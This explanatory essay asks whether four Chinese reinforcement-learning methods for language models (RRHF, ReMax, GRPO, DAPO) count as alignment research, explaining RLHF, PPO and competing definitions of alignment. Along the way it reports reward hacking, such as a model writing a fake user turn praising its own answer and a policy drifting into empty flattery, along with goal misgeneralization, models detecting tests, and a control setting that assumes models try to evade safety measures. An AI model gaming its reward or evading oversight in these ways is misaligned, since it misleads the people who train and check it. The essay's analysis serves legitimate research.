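# Whether Chinese reinforcement-learning methods for language models count as alignment research

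## How language models are trained after pretraining

Between 2023 and 2025, research groups in China published four influential methods for training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) and *ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) offered simpler ways to fit a model to human preferences. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called GRPO to make models better at solving mathematical problems, and *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) modified GRPO for the same purpose. Anyone compiling a survey of Chinese research on AI alignment, roughly the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, has to decide whether to include each of these papers.

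Including the four methods in a survey of Chinese alignment research would also mean including the later papers that adjust them, and excluding them all may leave a much smaller field. The choice matters because people read such surveys to judge how much Chinese laboratories do about AI safety. All four methods descend from a technique that many researchers regard as alignment work. The surveyor needs to know what the methods do to a model in order to make a reasoned choice.

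In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a vast body of text. A pretrained model writes fluently, but Li and colleagues note that it often fails to follow instructions or answer the way people would like. All later training is called post-training. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores on its own attempts. In that field, the language model is called a "policy", a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt, and post-training changes those probabilities.

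### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known method of post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It became standard after Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it at OpenAI to build a family of models called InstructGPT. They noted that larger models do not automatically follow a user's intent better, and can be untruthful, toxic or unhelpful. They reported that human evaluators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

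Engineers first fine-tune the pretrained model to imitate example answers, which gives the later stages a sensible starting point. They then sample two or more responses to the same prompt and ask people which they prefer. Yuan and colleagues used a dataset released by the American company Anthropic, in which each query comes with one response that people chose and one that they rejected, based on helpfulness and harmlessness.

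Nobody could compare all the responses that a model writes during training. The comparisons therefore serve to train a second model, the reward model, which learns to predict them. It takes in a prompt *x* and a response and gives out a single number *r*, the reward. Li and colleagues state the training objective: where people preferred response *a* to response *a′*, make the quantity

log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, a′) )

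as large as possible on average over the dataset. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and its output here works as the predicted probability that a person prefers *a*. If the two responses have equal rewards, that probability is 0.5; if the preferred one is two points ahead, it is about 0.88. Training thus pulls the two scores apart in the direction that people chose. Only differences enter the formula, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself.

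Next, during reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores each response, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. No person needs to read these responses. Human judgement is applied to them only through the reward model, which also has to score responses to prompts that nobody annotated.

The reward model is an approximation, so a policy trained to raise its score may produce responses that score well without doing what the designers meant the reward to measure. This known weakness is called reward hacking. Yuan and colleagues describe an example from dialogue training, where a model can continue past the end of its answer and write the user's next message, which confirms that the answer was very harmless and helpful. In their evaluation, they guarded against this by cutting off the text wherever the model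 began to write a new speaker's turn.

The usual general precaution is a KL penalty, which takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It charges the policy for moving away from the model it started as. If π is the current policy, ρ the starting model and *y* the response, the policy receives

R(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

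in place of the bare reward *R*, where β sets the price. Take β = 0.1 and a response that training has made twenty times as probable as it was at the start. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the penalty is 0.3, and the change pays only if the response earns at least that much in extra reward. Shao and colleagues describe the penalty as the standard defence against over-optimizing the reward model. It is a blunt one, since it charges the same for a useful change of habit as for a trick.

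### PPO and its four models

Early RLHF used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to turn scores into changes to the policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues published the algorithm in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), almost five years before InstructGPT. They did not have chatbots in mind and tested it on tasks including simulated robots and Atari games. In each round, PPO collects a batch of responses, works out which were better than expected, and uses that batch to update the policy in several small steps. A clipping rule keeps the steps small. Once a token's probability has moved by a set fraction in the favoured direction, commonly 20 percent, moving it further no longer improves the objective.

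For language models, this takes four networks at once. The policy is the model being trained. The reference model is a frozen copy of the starting policy, used to compute the KL penalty. The reward model scores the policy's outputs. The critic, which many papers call the "value model", predicts at each token how much reward is still to come.

Lambert illustrates the memory requirements in *Lecture 4* of his course on RLHF. If the policy, critic, reference model and reward model each have seven billion parameters, each takes about 14 gigabytes at ordinary 16-bit precision, or 56 gigabytes in total for the weights alone. Training requires much more memory for the policy and the critic, which have to store gradients and other working quantities as they learn, while the reference and reward models stay fixed. Li and colleagues found that at this size the critic and everything needed to train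 it took up 46 percent of GPU memory, compared with 4 percent for the reward model. On GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, they could not train a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with PPO without moving some of the stored data elsewhere, which slows training.

The critic lets PPO assign credit token by token and makes the updates less noisy. Lambert observes that, outside language models, PPO performed far better than the simplest alternative. The critic seems less worthwhile for language models. Shao and colleagues point out that the reward model usually scores only the last token of a response, so the critic must learn to make accurate predictions at every token from a single score. The critic also adds several settings to tune by hand. All four Chinese methods drop it. RRHF ranks responses against one another, ReMax compares each response with the one the policy produces by always picking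 its most probable next token, and GRPO and DAPO compare each response with the average of a group of responses.

### Baseline and advantage

A numerical example shows what the critic does and why something else can replace it. Suppose the policy generates four responses to one prompt, with rewards of 2, 4, 5 and 9. If the algorithm used these rewards directly, it would increase the probability of all four responses, including the worst, because all the rewards are positive. It would push hardest toward the best response, which would steer the policy correctly over a huge number of samples, but training would be erratic with a realistic number.

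The algorithm therefore subtracts a reference level, called the baseline, from each reward and uses the difference, called the advantage. The simplest baseline is the average reward, here 5, which gives advantages of −3, −1, 0 and +4. The update makes the first two responses less probable and the fourth more probable, and the third does not affect it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) states that, in general, subtracting a baseline that depends only on the situation, not on the response chosen, leaves the average direction of the update unchanged and can greatly reduce its random variation.

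In PPO, the critic provides the baseline. If a critic had predicted a reward of 6 for this prompt, the third response would have had an advantage of −1 and the fourth only +3. A poor prediction distorts the advantages, and a good one requires training a second large network. Averaging the rewards of a few extra responses requires some additional sampling but no second network.

### When a rule supplies the reward

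A program can check the results of some tasks, for example by comparing a sum with the right answer or running tests on a piece of code. Rewards based on such checks are called verifiable rewards. In *DAPO*, Yu and colleagues give a response a reward of 1 if its final answer is equivalent to the one in the answer key, and −1 if it is not.

This method uses neither human comparisons nor a reward model, so nobody's opinion of a response affects its score, either directly or through a learned prediction. People still have to choose the problems and supply the answer key beforehand. Yu and colleagues collected theirs from the web and from the official pages of mathematics competitions, partly by hand. To simplify checking, they had a language model reword problems whose answers had the form (a + √b)/c so that they asked for a + b + c instead, a whole number that a program can read without error.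 The finished set has about 17,000 problems.

They also dropped the KL penalty. They argue that RLHF is meant to adjust a model's behaviour while keeping it close to where it began, whereas a model that learns to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. In his Interconnects newsletter post *Recent reasoning research*, Lambert reports that many researchers give another reason, which is that the penalty no longer serves a purpose when there is no reward model to over-optimize against. Lambert agrees for training that starts from a pretrained model, but thinks the penalty could still help when a model has already learned to follow instructions. Removing the penalty also removes the need for a reference model, which leaves only the policy out of PPO's four networks.

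Yu and colleagues say they chose a rule over a reward model because of reward hacking. A rule reduces the opportunities for reward hacking but does not eliminate them, because this one checks only the final answer. The team behind Kimi k1.5, another Chinese reasoning model, found that a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning when the answer is easy to guess. According to Interconnects, the team excluded multiple-choice, true-or-false and proof questions for that reason. Verifiable rewards also do not cover the kind of judgements RLHF was meant to capture, such as whether advice was considerate or a refusal was appropriate, because no answer key can settle them.

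### The reward and the optimizer

The reward, which expresses what the developers want, is separate from the optimizer. From here on, "optimizer" means the method that turns rewards into changes to the policy, whatever the rewards measure. PPO, RRHF, ReMax, GRPO and DAPO are all optimizers, although Yu and colleagues also released a dataset and a reward rule along with DAPO.

Researchers have used the same reinforcement-learning algorithm with different kinds of reward. InstructGPT combined PPO with a reward model that OpenAI had trained on human rankings. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a project that Interconnects describes, also used PPO but rewarded only correct answers. Shao and colleagues ran GRPO with a learned reward model, while Yu and colleagues ran it with their answer-checking rule as the baseline for DAPO. In the example with four responses, the rewards 2, 4, 5 and 9 could have come from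 a model of human preferences, a count of passed tests, or a scorer that favours flattery. In each case, the advantages would be −3, −1, 0 and +4, and the algorithm would update the policy accordingly.

If a training run contains any information about what people value, most of it is in the reward. This makes the four papers hard to classify. All four propose substitutes for PPO that are more stable or need fewer resources, so a survey organized by optimizer would group them together. A survey organized by intended reward would separate the two papers about human preferences from the two about mathematics. Liu and colleagues organize their survey by reward, putting alignment and training with verifiable rewards in separate branches even though both use reinforcement learning.

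The reward and the optimizer are not completely separate. PPO as used in RLHF subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, while GRPO puts it in the optimizer's objective, so the same safeguard can be part of either. Designers also tend to have one kind of reward in mind, though an optimizer that suits one kind especially well can still run on another. Shao and colleagues note that GRPO's comparison of responses within a group suits reward models, which are themselves trained on comparisons. Li and colleagues designed ReMax around features of RLHF that PPO doesn't use.

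### The four papers

NeurIPS and ICML, which appear in the table, are major machine-learning conferences that select papers by peer review. The GRPO paper seems not to have been published at a peer-reviewed venue, since *Beyond Final Answers* (March 2026), a paper on testing models that reason about images, still cites it as a preprint.

| Method | Paper | First version | Institutions | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
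| RRHF | Yuan and colleagues | April 2023 | Alibaba DAMO Academy; Tsinghua University | NeurIPS 2023 (poster) |
| ReMax | Li and colleagues | October 2023 | Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen; Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data; Nanjing University; Polixir.ai; Pazhou Laboratory | ICML 2024 |
| GRPO | Shao and colleagues | February 2024 | DeepSeek-AI; Tsinghua University; Peking University | Preprint |
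| DAPO | Yu and colleagues | March 2025 | ByteDance Seed; Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research; University of Hong Kong | NeurIPS 2025 (main conference) |

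## What "alignment research" can mean

Researchers use the word "alignment" for at least three kinds of work, and a paper on one can have little to do with the others. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), a survey led from Peking University, acknowledges that the term has no universally accepted definition. Another survey, *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024), lists alignment work on superhuman AI, agents that follow instructions, and models that generate text.

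In the post-training sense, which is the widest, alignment is any post-training that makes a model do what its developers or users want. In the intent sense, it is work on making AI systems pursue human intentions and values. In the risk sense, it is work that lowers the risk of capable systems acting against human interests. These labels are not standard, and authors often switch between senses without saying so.

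### Training a model to do what people want

In the post-training sense, alignment means training a model toward any behavior its developers or users want. Teaching a model to answer in French, refuse requests for help with weapons, or write code in a company's house style would count.

Few authors state such a broad definition, but some adopt it in practice. In *Alignment and Safety in Large Language Models*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2025) begin with the alignment of models with human values, intentions and preferences, and trace the field back to early writing on the dangers of superintelligence. They then list helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty as the objectives of alignment. Helpfulness includes a model's use as a search engine, as a subject expert, and as an assistant that operates online tools. One of their examples is a project in which language models produced new algorithms for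 optimization problems. The reinforcement-learning methods they credit for such progress include PPO and, to judge from the citation, GRPO. On this view, a method that makes a model better at mathematics serves an alignment objective.

Lu and colleagues do rank the objectives. In the scheme they describe, a request has to pass a check for harm before the system tries to answer it helpfully. The ranking affects what a model should do when objectives conflict, but general helpfulness is still part of alignment. All of these authors work at American institutions, so the broad usage is not unique to China.

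Liu and colleagues, most of whom work at Fudan University or ByteDance, define alignment differently. They write of aligning models with human preferences, values and "specific task requirements", which sounds just as broad, but they list better reasoning as a separate goal in the same sentence. Their alignment chapter covers Constitutional AI, in which one AI system supervises another according to written principles, but the algorithms descended from GRPO are in the chapter on reasoning. Someone compiling alignment research would therefore include GRPO under one of these two surveys and exclude it under the other, though both date from the same year.

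Someone surveying the research can apply the post-training sense without guessing at anyone's motives, but it covers almost everything done to a model after pretraining. It also doesn't distinguish between what developers want and what users want. A company may want people to keep chatting for as long as possible, while its customers want a quick answer. Training that serves the company against its customers' interests would still count as alignment.

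### Human intentions and values

Ji and colleagues define alignment as the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. They say it concerns a system's objectives more than its capabilities. They describe an experiment with the video game CoinRun that shows the difference. An agent had learned to play through levels in which it was supposed to collect a coin. When researchers moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It had kept its skill but was using it to pursue the wrong goal. Ji and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, which they note can happen even when the reward is specified perfectly.

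Ji and colleagues break alignment down into four properties, abbreviated as RICE, which they regard as intermediate objectives on the way to alignment. Robustness means that a system keeps behaving as intended in unfamiliar conditions and under attack. Interpretability means that people can understand the system's reasoning and that the system does not conceal it. Controllability means that people can direct the system and intervene when they need to. Ethicality means that the system respects moral and social norms.

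Their framework divides the work into forward and backward alignment. Forward alignment is training, which includes learning from feedback, as in RLHF, and keeping the resulting behaviour intact when the system meets new conditions. Backward alignment is checking the system and governing its use, through safety evaluations, research on its inner workings, and regulation. The results of the checks guide the next round of training. Researchers can therefore do alignment work in this sense without training anything. A paper on reading a network's internal states would count, for example, though it would not under the post-training sense.

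One table in the survey is closely relevant to the four Chinese methods because it shows which RICE properties each line of research serves, and whether as a primary or secondary objective. It lists controllability and ethicality as primary objectives of RLHF and robustness as a secondary one. It groups reinforcement learning in general with imitation learning and two related techniques, and lists only controllability for that group, as a secondary objective. Ji and colleagues treat these general techniques as background. In their scheme, reinforcement learning is part of the subject but contributes little to alignment without human feedback.

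On a generous reading, the survey by Ji and colleagues could still support including training on mathematics. They count "value-neutral" preferences among human intentions, such as wanting a system to carry out a task, and this would cover wanting the right answer to a sum. They also define feedback as any information given to a system to align it with human intent, including scores from rules written in advance, so an answer key would qualify. Their emphasis on objectives over capabilities weighs against including it, since a model that gets a sum wrong usually lacks skill. The version of the survey that makes these distinctions dates from February 2024, the month DeepSeek published GRPO, so it was not written about the later wave of reasoning methods.

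Paul Christiano, who co-wrote a 2017 paper that is a standard reference for RLHF, defines alignment more narrowly. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he said he meant "intent alignment", which is when an AI is trying to do what you want it to do. His usual example of a misaligned system is one that tries to fill the world with paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

The definition depends on the word "trying". Suppose an AI assistant books a flight for the wrong day because it misread a date. It was trying to do what its user wanted, so it was intent-aligned but incompetent. If it reads the date correctly but picks an expensive flight to earn a commission, it is competent and misaligned. Better reading comprehension would prevent only the first problem.

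This distinction is hard to apply to a neural network because there is no agreed way to establish what a network is trying to do. Knowing its training objective is not enough, as the CoinRun agent shows. Christiano's definition also leaves out some dangers from well-meaning systems. For example, a system could try to help people but, through poor judgement, gradually distort what they value. Ji and colleagues' broader definition can more easily include such cases because it covers how a system behaves and includes respect for human values.

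### Reducing the risk from capable systems

Arb Research's third annual review, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, defines its subject as technical work intended to prevent future systems from having large unintended negative effects on the world. It calls this "AI safety", but the meaning is close to that of "alignment" in the risk sense.

Some of this work does not aim to change what a system is trying to do. Arb Research includes a field called control, in which researchers assume that an AI system is misaligned and actively trying to get around safety measures. They look for procedures for getting useful work from it while preventing sabotage. Success would lower the risk but leave the system as misaligned as before, so control counts as alignment research in the risk sense but not in Christiano's.

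Ji and colleagues observe that an AI that carries out a malicious user's wishes is aligned with that user but is still a serious threat to society. Research that makes models more obedient could therefore count as alignment in the other two senses and also increase the harm that some users can do.

Arb Research's review includes ordinary post-training under the name "iterative alignment", which it describes as nudging models by optimizing their output. The compilers estimate that more than 500 full-time-equivalent staff work on it "in some sense". They also list the assumptions under which this work would make future systems safe, including that the relevant capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment, and that training a model towards what people want will also steer it away from what they don't want. If those assumptions are wrong, post-training might produce a polite and useful model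 that is still dangerous. The review names sixteen papers on alignment after pretraining, several of them about honesty or manipulation. DAPO came out the same year but is not on the list. This is only weak evidence that the compilers excluded it deliberately, because they spent about two hours on each entry.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) presents a broader agenda. More than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, contributed in a personal capacity. The priorities include evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and ways to oversee the AI systems that developers now use to oversee other AI systems. They also include screening orders for synthetic DNA and removing abusive images from training data. Those two measures address people misusing AI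 rather than AI systems acting against human interests, and Arb Research leaves misuse out.

The same people can work with more than one of these definitions. Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI helped produce the Singapore document and co-wrote the Peking University survey. Concordia AI's own surveys of China cover severe risks from the most capable general models, a narrower subject than that of either document.

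Schemes can also classify individual topics differently. Ji and colleagues make robustness one of the four properties of an aligned system. According to *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) treat robustness and monitoring as safety problems separate from alignment with human values. A paper on resisting adversarial attacks would be alignment research under the first scheme and another kind of safety research under the second.

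### 对齐 and 安全

The Chinese word for alignment, 对齐 (*duìqí*), is an ordinary verb for lining things up, such as the margins of a text, and it is ambiguous in the same ways as the English word. Neither word specifies what a model should be aligned with, so a Chinese author who means values in particular can write 价值对齐, "value alignment". Machine-learning researchers also use both words for matching pictures to captions or words to their translations, so a survey of Chinese research that relies on a keyword search will pick up those papers too.

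The word 安全 (*ānquán*) is hard to translate because it means both "safety" and "security". It appears in the Chinese terms for food safety (食品安全), cybersecurity (网络安全) and national security (国家安全). The phrase 人工智能安全 (AI *ānquán*) can therefore refer to preventing an AI system from harming people, to protecting the system from attackers, or to both. A translator has to pick one English word, and English readers cannot tell whether the author intended the distinction. A project to stop thieves from copying training data could be listed in English as "AI safety", while a search for safety research could miss a paper on humans losing control of AI because its title was translated as "AI security". A surveyor therefore has to classify such work by the threat it describes.

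### Four tests for a paper

After choosing a definition, a surveyor still has to decide what to look at in each paper. The stated aim is the easiest thing to check, since it usually requires reading only the abstract and introduction. Arb Research's definition depends on aims, because it refers to work "intended" to prevent harm. This test can work for any of the three senses, because researchers may say they want more obedient models, models that respect human values, or less dangerous ones. It takes their own account seriously, but they can describe the same result in several ways, and they have a reason to mention alignment if it is attracting attention and funding.

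A second test is based on what the reward measures. It applies mainly to the intent sense of alignment, since people's wishes enter training mostly through the reward. A reward model trained on judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness passes, but an answer key for mathematics problems passes only on the generous reading of Ji and colleagues, in which wanting a correct answer is enough to count as an intention. The test cannot be applied to a paper that proposes no reward, and even a good reward does not guarantee that the model has learned the intended goal.

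The surveyor can instead compare the model's behaviour before and after training. This fits the post-training sense most directly, because it shows whether the model now does more of what developers or users want. It can also fit the intent sense if the evaluators separate the model's willingness from its skill. Results are harder to misrepresent than aims, but they depend on the particular model, dataset and reward as well as the new method, so it may be unclear which of them caused a change. Behaviour during an evaluation may also differ from behaviour elsewhere. Casper and Mindermann treat models' ability to recognize tests as a serious obstacle to safety research.

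The fourth test, which serves the risk sense, is whether a paper advances safety more than general capability. A method that makes systems safer and more powerful at the same rate may leave the overall danger unchanged. The essay *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* defines capabilities work as enhancing and expanding the abilities of AI systems, and alignment work as ensuring that they are safe, reliable and aligned with human values. It lists many topics that belong to both, most prominently RLHF, but also instruction following and ways of simplifying RLHF or changing its algorithm. Because of this overlap, a surveyor has to compare a paper's effects on safety and capability instead of sorting papers into two separate categories.

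The comparison can be written as a calculation. Let ΔS be the change a method produces in a safety score, ΔC the change in a capability score, and *b* the change in safety that usually accompanies one extra point of capability. The part of the safety gain that capability does not explain is

ΔS − b · ΔC

Suppose that, across many models, a ten-point gain in capability usually comes with a six-point gain in safety, so *b* is 0.6. A method that adds ten points of capability and seven of safety has an unexplained safety gain of 7 − 6 = 1. Another method adds one point of capability and four of safety, so its unexplained gain is 4 − 0.6 = 3.4. The second method raises safety less overall but has the larger unexplained gain, so it does more for safety specifically. The calculation depends on the quality of the scores, and some safety scores follow capability so closely that they measure little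 else.

One could object that the test penalizes researchers for progress that would have happened anyway. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* argues that existing incentives make capabilities research inevitable, or at least hard to slow, and encourages people to work on topics that advance both capabilities and alignment. If another team would have published the same capability gain a month later, a paper's contribution to safety may be the only part that matters. But someone surveying the literature can rarely know what other teams would have done.

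### Where the tests disagree

Three hypothetical papers illustrate the tests. The first presents an optimizer that reaches the same reward in half the computing time, whatever the reward measures. The second presents a reward model meant to score honesty. The third reports that a model trained on mathematics problems also follows ordinary instructions better.

| Test | Faster optimizer | Reward model for honesty | Mathematics-trained model |
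|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Depends on how the authors present it | Passes | Fails |
| What the reward measures | No verdict, since any reward will do | Passes if the score tracks honesty | Fails, except on a generous reading |
| Effect on behaviour | No change, only a lower cost | Unknown until someone trains a policy with it | Passes |
| Safety more than capability | Fails | Depends on what the score rewards | Probably fails |

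Classifying papers by their stated aims can separate two that present the same algorithm. Two teams could discover the same optimizer independently. If one demonstrated it on human preferences and called it an alignment method, while the other demonstrated it on mathematics, a survey based on aims would include only the first team's paper, though the algorithm would be equally useful from either. In the post-training sense both papers could count, since both make it cheaper to train a model to do what its developers want.

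Much depends on how the reward model for honesty scores answers, even though it looks like the easiest case. Lu and colleagues count factual accuracy as part of honesty, along with expressing uncertainty properly and recognizing the limits of one's knowledge. A model can become more accurate just by learning more facts, which is a gain in capability. Suppose a model is unsure of an answer and its best guess has a 20 percent chance of being right. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, guessing earns 0.2 on average and admitting ignorance earns 0, so training would teach the model to bluff. If a wrong answer instead earns −1, guessing earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, and the model does better to admit that it doesn't know. Both scoring rules reward accuracy, but only the one with the penalty encourages candour. Even a well-designed score may have unwelcome effects once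 a policy learns from it. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, a paper in Arb Research's list, names evasion as one possible effect.

It is hard to tell why the mathematics-trained model follows instructions better. Suppose it used to exceed word limits and now keeps to them. It may have become better at counting, or it may have been able to count all along and now give the limit more weight. Only the second change would make it more aligned in Christiano's sense. To investigate, the researchers could ask the original model to count the words in its own answers. If it counted correctly but still ignored the limits, poor counting probably wasn't the reason. Even if the researchers had no interest in alignment of any kind, their paper demonstrates it in the post-training sense. Without such a check, though, the paper leaves open whether the model is also more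 aligned in the intent sense.

The disagreements are between what researchers put into a project (its stated aim and reward) and what comes out of it (its effects on behaviour and safety). The honesty paper does well on inputs regardless of its results, while the mathematics paper produces a welcome result that was not its aim. A survey of how much effort Chinese laboratories deliberately devote to alignment should therefore give more weight to aims and rewards. Finding out whether Chinese research has made models safer requires looking at results, including those of papers that never mention alignment.

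## RRHF and ReMax: methods built for human preferences

RRHF and ReMax both count as alignment research if judged by their stated aim. Yuan and colleagues gave their paper the subtitle "Rank Responses to Align Language Models with Human Feedback without tears", and Li and colleagues described ReMax as a method "for Aligning Large Language Models". Both teams use "align" to mean fitting a model to human preferences. The RRHF paper also cites safety as a reason, because a pretrained model may write toxic, biased or criminal responses.

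The titles also emphasize practical advantages. "Without tears" in the RRHF title presumably refers to the difficulty of getting PPO to work, and the ReMax title describes its method as "Simple, Effective, and Efficient". How much each paper concerns human preferences, and how much it concerns reducing computation, depends on what the methods do.

### Ranking responses instead of maximizing a reward

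RRHF needs several responses to each prompt. Developers can collect them before training from any source, such as the model they are about to train, ChatGPT, or human writers. A reward model or a person then ranks the responses by scoring them. PPO, by contrast, can learn only from responses that its own policy generates.

The policy also gives each response a score, which is the average log-probability of its tokens. For a prompt *x* and a response *y* with *n* tokens, the score is

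p(y) = [ log π(y₁|x) + log π(y₂|x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ|x, y₁…yₙ₋₁) ] / n

Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so a score closer to zero means the policy assigns the response a higher probability. Without the division by *n*, a long response would score badly just for having more tokens.

Training then lowers a quantity called the loss, which has two parts. The ranking loss covers every pair of responses with different rewards:

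L_rank = sum over pairs of max( 0, p(worse) − p(better) )

A pair adds nothing if the policy already gives the better response the higher score. Otherwise it adds the size of the error. The fine-tuning loss applies only to the response with the highest reward and is the negative of its total log-probability:

L_ft = −n · p(best)

This is the usual loss in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Yuan and colleagues add the two parts without weighting them. When they made the ranking loss count 10 or 100 times as much, the results got worse.

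Suppose a reward model ranks response A first, B second and C third, while the policy currently gives them these probabilities:

| Response | Rank by reward | Tokens | Total log-probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | −12 | −1.2 |
| B | 2 | 20 | −16 | −0.8 |
| C | 3 | 10 | −10 | −1.0 |

The policy ranks A last when it should be first. The pair A and B adds −0.8 − (−1.2) = 0.4 to the ranking loss, and the pair A and C adds 0.2. B and C are in the right order, so they add nothing, and the ranking loss is 0.6. Training lowers this loss by raising the score of A and reducing the scores of B and C. The fine-tuning loss, which is 12, also raises A's score. If the method used total log-probabilities, A (−12) would already rank above B (−16), and that error would go uncorrected.

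The ranking loss would still be 0.6 whether A's reward was slightly higher than B's or a hundred times as large.

RRHF is a reinforcement-learning algorithm only in a loose sense. In the standard version, the responses are fixed before training, so the policy doesn't generate new ones as it improves, and some come from sources other than the policy. Yuan and colleagues describe the method as an extension of supervised fine-tuning, and with just one human-written response per prompt, it becomes ordinary fine-tuning. RRHF belongs with the other three methods because it serves the same purpose as PPO in RLHF.

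### RRHF against PPO

Yuan and colleagues tested RRHF on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset with three seven-billion-parameter models. These were Meta's LLaMA, Stanford's Alpaca (a LLaMA model trained to follow instructions), and a version of Alpaca they had further trained on the dataset's human-chosen responses. For each prompt, they sampled four responses from the starting model and added the chosen and rejected responses from the dataset. A publicly available reward model, trained on the same data, supplied the rewards for both RRHF and PPO.

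The table gives the average reward of each model's responses after training. Higher is better, so −1.03 is an improvement on −1.18.

| Starting model | Before training | After PPO | After RRHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | −1.89 | −1.62 | −1.34 |
| Alpaca | −1.18 | −1.03 | −1.03 |
| Alpaca, trained further | −1.46 | −1.25 | −1.19 |

Alpaca reached −0.96 after RRHF with a different way of sampling the four responses. These differences are hard to interpret by themselves. The responses that people chose averaged −1.24 and the ones they rejected −1.48, so the reward model scored Alpaca above the human choices even before RRHF or PPO training. The PPO settings also came from a software library's recipe for a different model, and careful tuning might have raised PPO's scores.

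For that reason, the human judgements matter more. Annotators who compared responses from the two trained Alpaca models preferred RRHF's in 27 percent of cases and PPO's in 25 percent, and called the other 48 percent ties. The two-point margin supports only a draw, although Yuan and colleagues write that RRHF outperforms PPO here. When compared with the responses people had chosen in the dataset, RRHF's responses won 59 percent of the time and lost 11 percent.

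The team also printed some responses and remarked that the RRHF model gives more detail. In one conversation, a user has just learned that vinegar can whiten clothes and is thinking of using Clorox as well. The RRHF model agrees that Clorox would work, explains that it is a brand of bleach, and suggests baking soda. The response in the dataset warns that Clorox is more toxic than vinegar. Chlorine bleach gives off poisonous gas when mixed with vinegar, so the more detailed answer could lead to harm if someone used both at once.

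RRHF's clearer advantage is that it needs fewer models. It keeps one in memory if the rewards are computed beforehand, or two if the reward model scores responses during training, while PPO keeps four. Sampling took four to six hours on eight GPUs, and training took about the same time. The memory savings are slightly offset because RRHF processes several responses to a prompt together, which uses more memory per prompt than PPO.

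Fixing the responses in advance also limits what the policy can learn. The average reward after training was close to the average reward of the best response in each prompt's collection (−1.02 and −0.95 for Alpaca). Yuan and colleagues conclude that RRHF teaches a model to produce on its first attempt what it would otherwise find by sampling several responses and keeping the best.

They removed this limit in another experiment, where the policy kept writing new responses during training and the reward model scored them. The average reward rose to 0.34, far above every other result, but this was reward hacking, because the responses had become friendly and empty, full of thanks and offers of further help. Adding a KL penalty made the text sensible again and lowered the reward to −0.86, still better than standard RRHF. The penalty also required a reference model, and training with new responses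 took about 30 hours. Standard RRHF therefore needs less computation and gives the policy less opportunity to exploit the reward model, but it achieves a lower reward.

### A greedy response in place of the critic

Li and colleagues kept reinforcement learning and asked when a critic is worth using. They say it helps when the same action can lead to different outcomes, because its prediction averages over them. It also helps when each attempt takes a long time, because making a prediction is quicker than finishing the attempt. Their example of a task with both features is the strategy game StarCraft II, in which a match may last an hour.

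In text generation, each token the policy picks is just added to the existing text. A model with fewer than seven billion parameters usually finishes a response within ten seconds, and the reward model scores it only at the end. Developers can therefore estimate a policy's expected reward on a prompt by generating a response and scoring it.

ReMax therefore returns to REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams developed in the late 1980s and early 1990s. REINFORCE samples a response and shifts the model's parameters in the direction that would make the response more probable, scaling the step by the reward. These updates are correct on average but vary widely. When Li and colleagues used REINFORCE on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the updates became very large and the reward stayed low.

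Their remedy is a second response to the same prompt, written by always choosing the most probable next token. They call it the greedy response. If *a* is the sampled response with *T* tokens, and *ā* the greedy one, the update for one prompt follows

Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | x, a₁…aₜ₋₁) · [ r(x, a) − r(x, ā) ]

where the sum runs over the tokens of *a*, and ∇ stands for the direction that increases the quantity after it most quickly. Training averages this over a batch of prompts. The expression in square brackets is the advantage, with the reward of the greedy response as its baseline.

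If the greedy response to a prompt gets a reward of 4 and the sampled response gets 5.5, the sampled response's advantage is +1.5, and the update makes each of its tokens more probable. If the sampled response gets 2.5 instead, its advantage is −1.5, and its tokens become less probable. Plain REINFORCE would weight the update by the reward of 2.5 and reinforce this poor response. On a harder prompt, the greedy response might get −3 and the sampled one −1. The sampled response's advantage is then +2, even though its reward is negative.

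A network gives every possible token a raw number and converts these numbers into probabilities. If a chosen token has probability 0.2, its log-probability rises at a rate of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 as its raw number increases. For the response that earned 2.5, ReMax multiplies this rate by −1.5 to get −1.2, so it lowers the token's raw number. Plain REINFORCE would multiply the rate by 2.5 to get 2, and so raise the number.

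The greedy response supplies the baseline in place of a critic, so there is no second network to train. The baseline varies with the prompt and rises as the policy improves, because the greedy response improves too. Since it does not depend on the sampled response, it leaves the average direction of the update unchanged. Li and colleagues also proved that the baseline makes updates less erratic when the response is a single token chosen from two, both tokens have positive rewards, and the better one has a probability of at most one half. In the 2023 version of the paper, they left more general cases as a conjecture.

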